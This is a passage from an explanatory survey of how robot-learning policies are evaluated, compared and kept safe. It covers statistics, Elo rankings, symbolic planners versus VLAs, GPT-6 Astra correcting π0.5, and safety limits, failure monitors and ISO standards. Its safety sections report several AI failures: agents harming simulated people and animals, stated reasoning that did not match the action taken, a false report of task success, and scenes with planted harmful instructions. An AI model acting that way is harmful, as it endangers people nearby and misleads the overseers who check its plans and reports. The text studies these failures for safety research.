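The first row applies to RoboDojo's real tasks, since most policies score 0 out of 10 on most of them. That score rules out a reliable robot, but a robot that succeeds one time in five would still get it fairly often.

Pooling the real-robot trials across tasks makes the comparison more precise. π0.5 succeeded in 23 of 180 trials (12.8%, with an interval of about 9% to 18%) and OpenWAM-α in 44 of 180 (24.4%, with an interval of about 19% to 31%). The intervals do not overlap, so OpenWAM-α's lead is probably real. The same paper also tested a robot hand that was not in OpenWAM-α's pretraining data. With that hand, OpenWAM-α collected shuttlecocks in changed conditions in 4 of 15 trials and π0.5 in 3 of 15, which is no evidence of a difference.

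The formula accounts only for chance variation between trials. Retraining the same policy with a different random seed can make the robot perform better or worse, and Chen and colleagues trained only one seed per robot type for the real tests. The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but ten attempts with the cup in the same place mostly test one situation, so ten different placements are more informative. Even many trials in one kitchen do not measure the success rate in another.

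### Comparing two policies blind

Establishing which of two policies is better is often easier than measuring how good each one is. In a *paired* test, both policies attempt the same task from the same starting scene, so neither gets an easier layout. Only pairs with different outcomes help show which policy is better. If the outcomes differ in six scenes and one policy succeeds in five of them, two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time, so more pairs are needed.

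The test is *blind* if the evaluator doesn't know which policy is running. Otherwise, an evaluator who expects one policy to win might place the cup more carefully for it or judge its doubtful grasps more leniently.

RoboArena applies blind paired testing to real robots in different laboratories. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post, describes how volunteers compare pairs of policies on a single Franka arm, mostly on pick-and-place tasks. A rating system turns the results into a ranking. In the Elo system, originally from chess, a policy that is D points ahead should win a share of

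1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of its comparisons. A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning about 64% of them. A rating shows how policies compare with each other, and the top policy may still fail most of its tasks.

RoboArena depends on volunteers completing the evaluations assigned to them. According to the post, some teams often did not, and RoboArena now marks policies with few comparisons. If a team leaves out comparisons that its favourite policy was losing, that policy's rating comes out too high. At the time of the post, a model from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI was competing for first place with few comparisons. On RoboDojo, Spirit v1.5 succeeded in 0.14% of simulated trials and 0.6% of real ones. Neither ranking could have been used to predict the other, but both results could be right because RoboDojo's tasks are harder and use two arms.

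Simulation avoids the shortage of volunteers. RoboLab runs each of its 120 tasks at least ten times, giving at least 1,200 trials per policy. With that many trials, the confidence interval around a 28% success rate is about 2.5 percentage points either way. NVIDIA states on the leaderboard that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's Elo ratings, but gives no figure there. A strong correlation would make RoboLab useful for choosing which policies to try on a real arm, but a policy that succeeds 28% of the time in simulation could still have a different success rate in a kitchen.

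The correlation is also less useful for comparing policies with similar scores. On RoboLab, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of trials and DreamZero in 25.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The blog post lists DreamZero among RoboArena's leaders. It describes those leaders as VLAs and world action models, so the correlation may not extend to language-model agents such as AMP1, which now leads RoboLab.

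RoboDojo's own simulated and real rankings agree less well. Their rank correlation is 0.58 for the ten policies with both kinds of result, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. InternVLA-A1 was eighth of the ten in simulation and second on the real robots. Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks, because Chen and colleagues did not design the two sets to match. They also attribute some of it to camera calibration, motor delays and unstable contact, which the simulator does not fully reproduce.

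## Comparing the designs on the same tasks

RoboDojo and RoboLab mostly compare policies that share a design. Comparing different designs is harder because the robots often differ in more than their controllers. If only one robot has a depth camera, the gap between their success rates is partly due to the camera. A fair comparison has to keep five things the same.

| What to hold equal | How a difference can mislead |
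|---|---|
| Starting scenes | One robot may get cups that are easier to reach |
| Sensors | Camera positions and a depth map raised GPT-6 Astra's success on four LIBERO-Plus tasks from 47.5% to 67.5% |
| Training data | One policy may have practised the test task while the other has never met it |
| Supplied functions | A ready-made grasping function does part of the work, as URAI's tools did |
| Time | A step limit up to ten times longer raised Astra's success on RoboDojo to 81.9% |

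Few experiments manage all five, because the designs learn from different things. A VLA needs demonstrations, a symbolic planner needs rules, and Astra usually has no robot training for the task. Two recent sets of experiments come closer than most, and we can check where each one falls short.

### Planning with explicit rules

*Symbolic planning* is much older than language models. It describes a scene as a list of facts and each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. For the counter where a white cup stands inside the blue one, an action might look like this:

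```
take(cup)
    requires:  gripper is empty, nothing is inside the cup
    changes:   gripper holds the cup
```

A search program then looks for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The sequence can't start with the blue cup, because the white one is inside it. If the facts and rules are correct, every plan the program finds is valid.

Engineers usually write the rules by hand, often in a format called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, instead learn both the rules and the robot's skills from a few demonstrations:

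1. Each demonstration comes with a picture of the scene before and after it. A person labels the change and marks which pictures show the same arrangement. The result is a graph in which each point is an arrangement and each arrow is a move.
2. A solver finds the simplest set of facts and rules that would produce exactly this graph, and writes it in PDDL.
3. The rules show which objects each action affects. The software removes all other objects from that skill's training data and gives the remaining positions relative to the gripper.
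4. The software splits each skill into short steps, such as reaching and grasping, and trains a small diffusion policy for each.

On the robot, an ordinary planning program searches for a sequence of skills, and the small policies carry it out. The set of skills is fixed, as in SayCan, but SayCan uses a language model to choose among them.

The method assumes that the graph is complete and free of errors. It also needs an accurate estimate of where to grasp each object. A new kind of action, such as screwing, requires more demonstrations and more matched pictures.

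### Towers of Hanoi

Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, compared this method with π0 on a simulated version of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack from one place to another, one piece at a time, and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. The team replaced the discs and rods with numbered blocks and flat platforms, which are easier to handle. The shortest solution for n blocks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three blocks need seven moves and four need 15.

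All the systems had the same two cameras and the same readings from the arm. The symbolic system used a trained object detector and a small regression model to estimate the blocks' positions from the images. It learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, with no complete games among them.

The team fine-tuned π0 twice with LoRA, using 300 recorded episodes. Half were full games with three of the four blocks, and half started from other legal arrangements. The end-to-end version received one instruction, "Play Towers of Hanoi", for the whole game. The planner-guided version received short commands, such as picking the blue block, and the simulator triggered the next command when the current one was done. These commands always came from a perfect plan, so any failure was in the execution.

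| | π0 end to end | π0 with a perfect plan | Symbolic planner with learned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Share of the three-block game completed | 49.6% | 23.9% | 97.3% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Share of the four-block game completed | 2.5% | 3.6% | 84.4% |

None of the systems had trained on the four-block game. With about 50 episodes per setting, the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

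Small errors in movement could account for most of the three-block result. If each of the seven moves succeeded independently 87% of the time, the robot would finish 0.87⁷, or 38%, of its games, close to the 34% observed. The same calculation gives 3% for the planner-guided version and 93% for the symbolic system. However, the failures were not spread evenly across the moves. Many end-to-end games failed within the first two moves, and most of the others were completed.

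In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reads the experiment as evidence that VLAs share a weakness of language models, which solve small versions of this puzzle but fail on larger ones. The four-block result fits this reading, since the end-to-end π0 appeared to repeat the movements it had learned for three blocks. The three-block result fits less well, because Duggan and colleagues attribute those failures mainly to inaccurate movement. π0 often retried a missed grasp but kept missing the right position.

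The planner-guided version's failure is more surprising, because Hu and colleagues found that a planner greatly improved a VLA on long tasks. A possible explanation comes from the first move of the four-block game, which puts the top block on the middle platform, whereas in the three-block game that block goes on the right one. π0 received the correct command but still carried the block toward the right platform, and the block reached the middle only because the gripper accidentally dropped it on the way. This resembles the lock-in that Huang and colleagues measured with π0.5.

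Duggan and colleagues suggest that the variety of training examples for each command may have made π0 less precise. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a system that might help, though it has not been tried in this experiment. The system trains a VLA with one fixed wording per skill and starts the next step only when a trained classifier and a rule about the gripper both indicate that the current step is finished.

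### Can a VLM supply the plan?

To test whether a VLM could produce the perfect plans, Duggan and colleagues gave three VLMs a picture of the start, a picture of the goal and the rules, and asked for a list of commands. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, produced the shortest possible plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid plan in the other 16%. It took 63 seconds per plan on average. Qwen2.5-VL, with seven billion parameters, and the smaller PaliGemma never produced a valid plan.

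The test does not show whether an invalid plan came from misreading a picture or from poor reasoning. Each model also had to write the whole plan at once. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a planner built on general-purpose models completed the puzzle in multiple trials. Its software kept an updated list of the objects and their arrangement.

Another option is to have the VLM read the scene and a symbolic planner search for a plan. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did substantially better this way than larger models that chose actions directly. The VLM can recognise a dirty cup, which the planner cannot, and the planner's search includes only moves that the rules allow.

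### How much energy each one used

Fine-tuning π0 end to end took over 40 hours on one graphics card and used 68.5 megajoules, or about 19 kilowatt-hours. Training the symbolic system took 34 minutes and used 0.85 megajoules, about 1.2% as much energy. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* gives the figure as 1%. These numbers exclude the energy used for π0's original training, which is spread over everyone who uses the model.

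The proportionally large saving in training energy amounts to little money, since 19 kilowatt-hours costs a few dollars in most places. Energy use on the robot matters more because it recurs with every task. A three-block game took 7.96 kilojoules with the end-to-end π0 and 0.83 with the symbolic system, which ran without a graphics card. Dividing by their success rates of 34% and 95% gives 23.4 kilojoules per completed game for π0 and 0.87 for the symbolic system, a factor of 27. These measurements include the computer's processors but not the motors of a real arm.

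The four-block figures look better for π0 (5.77 kilojoules against 1.44), but only because the software ended a game after 750 steps without progress, which reduced the energy used in failed games.

### Does the puzzle favour the planner?

The most serious objection to this result is that the Towers of Hanoi is close to an ideal case for symbolic planning. Its rules are exact, its objects never change, and four blocks on three platforms have only 3⁴ = 81 legal arrangements, whereas the possible arrangements of a kitchen can't be listed in this way. The result therefore applies best to work with fixed procedures, such as industrial assembly, which is where Duggan and colleagues recommend the method.

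π0 was also trained on six times as many recordings, including full games, but it lacked information that the symbolic system had. People had labelled the symbolic system's moves and matched its pictures, and its graph showed which moves were possible. Its skills also received block positions from a detector trained for these blocks, while π0 had to find the blocks in the images.

A third problem is a default setting in π0's fine-tuning software that converts target positions into movements, although the team's recordings already contained movements. The team kept the setting to match the published code, whose developers later changed the default. Duggan and colleagues say that switching it off does not change the overall pattern, but they give no success rates for that test. The 34% may therefore understate what π0 can do, although a different setting is unlikely to close a gap of 61 percentage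 points.

A separate experiment on a real arm answers some of these doubts. In *Vector-Quantized World Model*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and Cosmos Policy on a physical four-disk puzzle, with 18 runs per setting, and compared both with a system that searches for a plan without written rules. This system chooses representative camera views that its learned controller can reliably reach, learns which view can follow which, and finds the shortest path to the goal. The controller then moves the arm from one view to the next, using the cameras to correct errors. The table shows the average share of the task completed.

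| System and training data | One move | 15 moves |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, full solutions | 100% | 23% |
| Cosmos Policy, full solutions | 100% | 76% |
| Search over learned views, full solutions | not given | 99.6% |
| π0.5, pieces of up to five moves | not tested | 3% |
| Cosmos Policy, pieces of up to five moves | not tested | 5% |
| Search over learned views, random legal moves | not tested | 100% |

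So the difficulty also occurs outside simulation, in models other than π0 and in more than one software setting. The search could combine short pieces into a full solution, which neither the VLA nor the world action model could do. Cosmos Policy's 76% shows that a policy without a search can still score fairly high if its training includes the whole solution.

The experiment does not resolve the objection about the puzzle itself. The robot recorded its practice moves automatically, and a symbolic planner ensured that they were all legal. The search then ignored any transition absent from the data, so it still relied on the rules indirectly. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies less structured tasks, clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments, using a VLA guided by an explicit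 graph of the steps.

### A general-purpose model that checks a VLA's movements

Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* compares direct control with a closer partnership between Astra and π0.5. In the partnership, π0.5 proposes the next 50 commands, and Astra receives a preview of where they would take the grippers. Astra then either runs the first 1 to 15 commands or replaces the proposal with its own correction of 1 to 5 commands. At RoboDojo's 25 hertz, Astra looks again after at most 0.6 seconds of π0.5's movement or 0.2 seconds of its own.

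Astra might accept π0.5's reach towards a cup, detect that the fingers are about to close beside the handle, shift the gripper 2 cm, then let π0.5 continue. The simulator pauses while Astra decides, as it does in most tests of Astra.

The team ran three tests of ten tasks each, with five trials per task.

| Test | π0.5's training for it | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra and π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
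| RoboDojo (success rate) | Fine-tuned on the benchmark | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| Dexterous hands (partial-credit score) | 100 demonstrations per task | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |
| RoboLab (success rate) | Recordings from elsewhere | 36% | 98% | 92% |

When Astra and π0.5 worked together, Astra supplied only 14.4% of the executed commands on RoboDojo and 12.0% with the dexterous hands. The rest came from π0.5 unchanged. With the hands, most of Astra's corrections dealt with missed grasps, dropped objects and failed placements.

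On RoboDojo, the pair did better than Astra alone at tasks that depend on movement. The pair succeeded in all ten trials of folding clothes and putting bottles in a bin, while Astra alone succeeded in three. Astra alone was better at sorting objects, succeeding in all five trials while the pair succeeded in three.

The hands test shows how much Astra depends on π0.5's movements. Without them, Astra often closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away. When an object fell into a position that π0.5 could not handle, Astra had to invent a grasp and often failed. It also sometimes misjudged whether a task was complete, and in one trial it declared success while an egg lay on its side.

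A related experiment used two robot hands to stack two disks on a Towers of Hanoi peg. Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in five of ten trials, with Astra supplying 26.4% of the commands. In one successful trial, π0.5 was about to release a disk that was still above the stack. Astra lowered the disk until it touched the stack, then returned control to π0.5 for the release.

Astra could not turn an object within the fingers on its own. A policy trained for the task kept a rotating cylinder within tolerance of its target angle 76.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Astra. Astra usually kept hold of the cylinder but barely turned it, because turning requires some fingers to let go while others support the weight.

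### How equal the conditions were

The hands test is the fairest of the three tests because all three systems ran the same 50 cases, and π0.5 was the same model whether it ran alone or with Astra. π0.5 with Astra beat π0.5 alone on eight tasks and tied on two. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur in under 1% of experiments.

On RoboDojo, the pair and Astra alone started from the same scenes, but the Galbot team calculated π0.5's 15.7% by weighting its published results to match their own mix of tasks and scenes. They also picked tasks partly by π0.5's success rate, with six of the ten from the lowest band. This left plenty of room for Astra to help, so the improvement would probably be smaller on a typical set of tasks.

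The RoboLab comparison is the least equal. Astra could repeat attempts, and two of its runs had a limit of 500 decisions instead of the usual 180. π0.5's results came from earlier runs with different starting scenes. Jim Fan's team measured 66.3% for Astra in direct control on all 120 RoboLab tasks, so its higher score on these ten means either that they are easier than average or that the repeat attempts helped. Even so, these differences alone are unlikely to explain the gap of 62 percentage points between Astra and π0.5.

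### Why the order changed on RoboLab

The Galbot team attribute the change to how well π0.5's training matched each test. π0.5 had been trained on the tasks in RoboDojo and in the tests with the hands, so most of its proposals were useful. It had not been trained on the RoboLab tasks, and Astra may have used its decisions there to correct poor proposals.

A simpler possibility is that the RoboLab tasks left little room for a partner to improve the results. They mostly involved picking up and placing objects with one arm, and Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. π0.5 succeeded more often on RoboLab than on RoboDojo, so its own success rate is a poor guide to how much it will help as a partner.

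The team's tests in RoboCasa365's simulated kitchens distinguish better between the two explanations. Each system attempted 15 tasks five times each, from the same starting scenes. π0.5 had trained on ten of the tasks. The table gives successes out of 25.

| Kind of task | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra and π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills, in π0.5's training | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Several steps, in π0.5's training | 3 | 4 | 7 |
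| Several steps, not in π0.5's training | 1 | 14 | 9 |

On the ten tasks that π0.5 had trained on, the pair did better than Astra alone on five and equally well on five. On the five untrained tasks, the pair did worse on four. Astra alone had 14 successes out of 25, so a ceiling effect cannot explain why adding π0.5 made the results worse. This is the best evidence for the team's explanation, although the software that managed Astra's context also differed somewhat between the two conditions.

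### What five trials per task can support

A robot that folds clothes in five of five trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 57% to 100%, and one that succeeds in two of five could have a rate from 12% to 77%. Results for single tasks are therefore little more than examples.

The totals are more reliable but still imprecise. On RoboDojo, the pair's 24 successes in 50 trials are consistent with success rates of 35% to 61%, and Astra's 13 with rates of 16% to 40%. Since trials of the same task are not fully independent, it also helps to count by task. The pair had the higher success rate on five tasks, Astra on two, and they tied on three. Two equally good systems would split at least this unevenly 45% of the time. The pair is probably better on these ten tasks, but the data does not establish that it would be better on others.

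On RoboLab, the pair had only three fewer successes than Astra alone, which could easily be chance. Adding π0.5 brought no visible benefit there, but the difference is too small to conclude that it did harm. In the kitchens overall, the pair had 29 successes, Astra alone had 25, and π0.5 alone had 17. The pair's lead over Astra alone could also be chance, but its lead over π0.5 alone probably is not.

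Adding Astra can also make the VLA fail at tasks it sometimes completes alone. π0.5 alone set a mug under the coffee machine in three of five trials and washed lettuce in two of five. With Astra reviewing its movements, it failed all ten trials. A team with a trained policy should therefore test it both alone and with the second model, from the same starting scenes, and compare the results task by task before letting that model override it.

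## Keeping the robot within limits and tracing its failures

Suppose the robot carries the clean white cup to the shelf but opens its gripper 4 cm short of the edge, and the cup falls and breaks. Whoever maintains the robot needs to know why, and how much they can find out depends on the controller's design.

### Tracing a broken cup

If a program moved the robot, the program's log can contain the value of every variable. An engineer might find that `free_spot("shelf")` returned a point in front of the shelf, correct the function, and test it on the saved image. But if a cup slipped because a trained network chose a bad grasp, the log shows which network chose the grasp, but not why.

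If a planner directed a VLA, the log contains the subgoal "put the white cup on the shelf". The subgoal was correct, so the fault was in the movement, but the log does not show why the VLA opened the gripper early.

The log of an end-to-end VLA contains only its inputs (images, joint angles and the instruction) and its output commands. If the gripper opened too early, engineers can rerun the network with one input changed, such as by hiding the wrist camera's image, and check whether the error recurs. For a model such as π0, which generates each chunk of actions from random noise, they also have to reuse the same noise. These tests can show which inputs mattered, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers usually respond with more training, which can change other movements too.

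Under direct control, the log contains each target and the distance by which the gripper missed it. If the model chose a point 4 cm short of the shelf and the arm reached that point, the model misjudged the position. If the target was on the shelf and the arm stopped short, the fault is in the arm or its software. The log may also include the model's explanation for its choice, but that explanation may be wrong.

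### A correct plan with the wrong movement

A robot's movements may not match its plan, even when the plan is readable, and the mismatch can be dangerous. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-6 Astra to close a simulated microwave while a cat was in the door's path. When they asked whether this was risky, Astra identified the danger. When it controlled the robot, it planned to keep clear of the cat but still hit the cat with the door, so someone who checked only the plan could have approved the action.

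Writing down reasons before acting did not make the robots safer. Across 12 VLM agents, the harm rate was 41.0% with a short piece of written reasoning and 39.5% without it. In the main tests, the agents wrote their thoughts after choosing their actions, so a thought could be an after-the-fact justification.

Zhang and colleagues are similarly cautious about Astra's note that it had confused forward with backward, because Astra might have recovered without writing it. Engineers can better test a stated reason by changing the thing it mentions. If the robot's stated reason for moving left is to avoid a bottle, they can remove the bottle and see whether the robot still moves left.

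Since neither a readable plan nor a stated reason guarantees a safe movement, something else has to limit what the arm can do.

### Limits that work without the model

A *speed limit* reduces the energy of a collision and the distance the arm needs to stop. Halving the speed cuts the arm's kinetic energy to a quarter. The robot also has to react in time. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes 0.4 seconds to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.64 metres. At Astra's average response time of 18.3 seconds in the memory tests, they would cover 29 metres. The stop therefore has to come from a fast controller that does not wait for the model.

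A *force limit* stops or slows the arm when it pushes too hard. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, force limits usually matter for contact over a large area, while pressure limits matter for sharp edges. A force of 50 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres gives a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre. On a knife edge of 0.1 square centimetres, the same force gives 500 newtons per square centimetre.

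*Collision checks* compare the planned path with the known shapes of the robot and its surroundings. They can miss a cup that someone has just moved, or a camera that engineers forgot to include in the model of the arm. *Restricted zones* keep the gripper out of chosen areas. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated setup, the software rejected targets outside a box around each arm. The two boxes overlapped by a metre from left to right, so the boxes alone would not keep the arms apart. Zhang and colleagues state that their checks do not guarantee safe or collision-free movement.

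Software can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as turning the stove off before putting anything on it. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes Safety Chip, which checks proposed actions against such rules, blocks violations and prompts the model again.

The last protection is an *emergency stop*. Anthropic describes a robot that ran towards a group of programmers, as it had been told to, until the event's organiser grabbed it and switched it off. A check for invalid commands would not have helped, because every command was valid. Stopping can itself be hazardous if the gripper drops what it is holding. IBF Solutions explains that the current industrial standard also requires a normal stop, which should not release the load unintentionally.

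### Equipment damage in the RoboProbe trials

Zhang and colleagues, the RoboProbe team, stopped testing Astra on real arms after it repeatedly issued "physically unreasonable or unsafe actions". Some of these actions damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt. The team does not report which parts broke or which commands broke them, so readers cannot tell whether a lower force limit, a better collision check or a different interface would have prevented the damage.

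The team kept 33 trials of 12 tasks from around the time of the stop. Astra completed one, stacking bowls, and its average partial-credit score was 7 out of 100. These trials are a selected sample, so they do not measure its general reliability. The team concludes that robots need independent safety checks and ways to stop them, so that safety does not depend on the model's judgement alone.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 both struck the table with a real arm, and that Grok 4.7 also hit the wrist camera. The team excluded Luna from the main real-robot tests because its movements were unpredictable. A restricted zone just above the table could prevent some of these collisions if it allowed for everything attached to the gripper.

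### When a permitted movement does harm

A robot arm can stay within every speed, force and collision limit and still lower a phone into a bowl of water, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in tests by Zhu and colleagues. In the same tests, Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. To recognise such hazards, a controller has to identify the objects and predict what could happen to them.

The team built 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones to test such hazards. Some requests were dangerous from the start, while others became dangerous when a hand or a pet entered the target container. Some scenes contained a note or a screen with harmful instructions for the robot. The team counted likely harm as well as actual harm, which included carrying a knife over someone's hand even if nothing fell.

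Their safety system, LEASH, gives the planner a list of safety rules and checks the request before planning, each action before it runs, and each release or pour within a longer skill. A separate model uses the camera images to produce a safety score from 0 to 1. An action that scores 0.5 or lower does not run, and the planner has to choose another. The table shows how often the robot caused harm.

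| Planner | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, without LEASH | Real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
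| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

No harm in 13 trials is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 23%. The planners without LEASH also lacked the safety rules, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the checks. In simulation, the first check blocked only about half of the unsafe requests, and the planner, which had the rules in its prompt, refused the rest.

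LEASH added less than 2% to the average time per run for Astra and Sol. It is a learned safeguard that can misjudge a scene, so it complements fixed limits but cannot replace them. Within a long skill, it also monitors only releases and pours, so it would not catch a VLA swinging a knife towards someone halfway through a movement.

Avoiding harm sometimes meant failing the task. With LEASH, the four planners that caused no harm on the real arm each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. All four failed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and passing someone a small knife, although Astra and Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation.

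### Recognising danger and acting on it

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognize physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with "constitutions", or written rules for robots. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues then built ASIMOV-2.0 from reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025).

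In written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely kind of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate when judging an action's effect on safety, where the top models scored 74%. Recognising risks was harder in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

The models did worse when they had to apply the limits of a particular robot. For example, a model might be told that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kg and asked to point to objects the robot can lift. Across the models, 38.6 to 75% of answers broke the stated limits.

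In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to identify the last moment in a video when a robot could have prevented an injury. Its answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average. The test didn't account for the time a robot would also need to compute and move. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that no benchmark yet measures the whole safety response on real robots.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a planner refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. *ARC* (2026) argues that passing the benchmark is necessary but not enough, because a pass does not certify a whole system or determine what a robot may do at a particular site.

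Chang and colleagues tested judgement and action in the same scenes. Their simulated benchmark has 91 hazardous scenes in which the only safe choice is not to carry out the instruction. The table shows results, in percent, for six of the 12 VLM agents.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm | Failed for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
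| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 26.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 23.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 39.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 63.4 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5 | 7.0 | 67.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 93.8 |

The first column somewhat overstates the models' judgement. The question itself prompts the models to look for risk, and the team asked it only about hazardous instructions, so a model that always answered yes would score 100%. Qwen's harm rate is low mostly because the model could not do the tasks.

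In about half of the harmful episodes, the agent's written thoughts never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the agents that the people and animals in the images were living beings lowered the harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%. The agents did worst on poisoning hazards, such as putting medicine within a baby's reach, which they refused only 6.7% of the time. A force limit would not help in these scenes because the robot touches nobody.

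VLAs cannot refuse in words, so the team counted staying still as a refusal. Only the original OpenVLA did this, in 4.4% of hazardous episodes, and it completed none of the safe tasks. Fine-tuning π0.5 on harmless demonstrations made it better at the safe tasks but raised its harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%.

### Detecting a VLA's failure while it happens

A success detector can trigger a retry after a failed attempt, but a failure monitor has to raise the alarm before the failure happens, such as before a cup falls. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a monitor for fine-tuned VLAs that combines two signals and needs neither examples of failure nor a second model.

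One signal measures how unusual the network's internal state is. During training, the software records the vectors in the network's last layer, with mean μ and covariance Σ. On the robot, it computes the distance D of a new vector f from that data:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

If the vector had only one number, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 3.5 would give a distance of 3. A large distance suggests that the robot is in a situation unlike those in its training data.

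The other signal compares successive action chunks where they overlap. If the old chunk puts the gripper at 12 cm at a certain moment and the new one puts it at 15 cm, the VLA's planned motion has changed. The software adjusts for speed, since a 3 cm difference matters more during a slow approach than during a fast swing.

These signals can miss a confident mistake. A robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong cup in a familiar kitchen may have a normal internal state and consistent action chunks. *ReAP* (2026) instead predicts risk from the action the robot is about to take. It cites related work that checks whether a VLA's actions match its stated reasoning. This check could help when the plan is right but the movement is wrong.

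False alarms also limit how useful a monitor is. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures but also raises an alarm in 10% of the successful attempts. It raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so if every alarm stops the robot, about two-thirds of the stops are unnecessary. Anyone choosing a monitor needs to know its detection rate, its false alarm rate and how early its alarms come.

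### What industrial standards require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself but excludes household products and service robots that the public can reach. It may cover a robot that sorts cups in a factory, but not the same robot in a home kitchen.

Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new first part requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 version. A safety function is a part of the control system that reduces risk, such as a speed limit or a protective stop. ANSI, the American standards institute, also lists new requirements for cybersecurity and a test of the maximum force some robots can exert.

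The second part covers the complete application and the area around it. According to The Robot Report, it emphasizes risk assessment. An application includes the objects the robot handles and its task program, according to IDEC, a supplier of automation equipment. Only an application can count as "collaborative", meaning suitable for work alongside people, so the same arm may be acceptable when it handles a plastic cup but not when it handles a knife.

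Learned controllers are hard to assess because a VLA can produce movements that nobody has seen, whereas an assessor can examine a fixed program's movements in advance. A practical approach is to treat the VLA as untrusted and assess the worst movement that the independent limits allow. Those limits stay in place when the VLA is retrained, but a new task or object still requires a new assessment.

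Certifying the model itself as a safety function would be much harder. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, sets reliability levels by the rate of dangerous failures. Level d, which is common in robotics, requires fewer than one per million hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million hours, or 340 years, of robot operation without a dangerous failure.

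Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can stop a robot when someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory using the model would still need a certified sensor and stop circuit that work when the model fails to notice someone.
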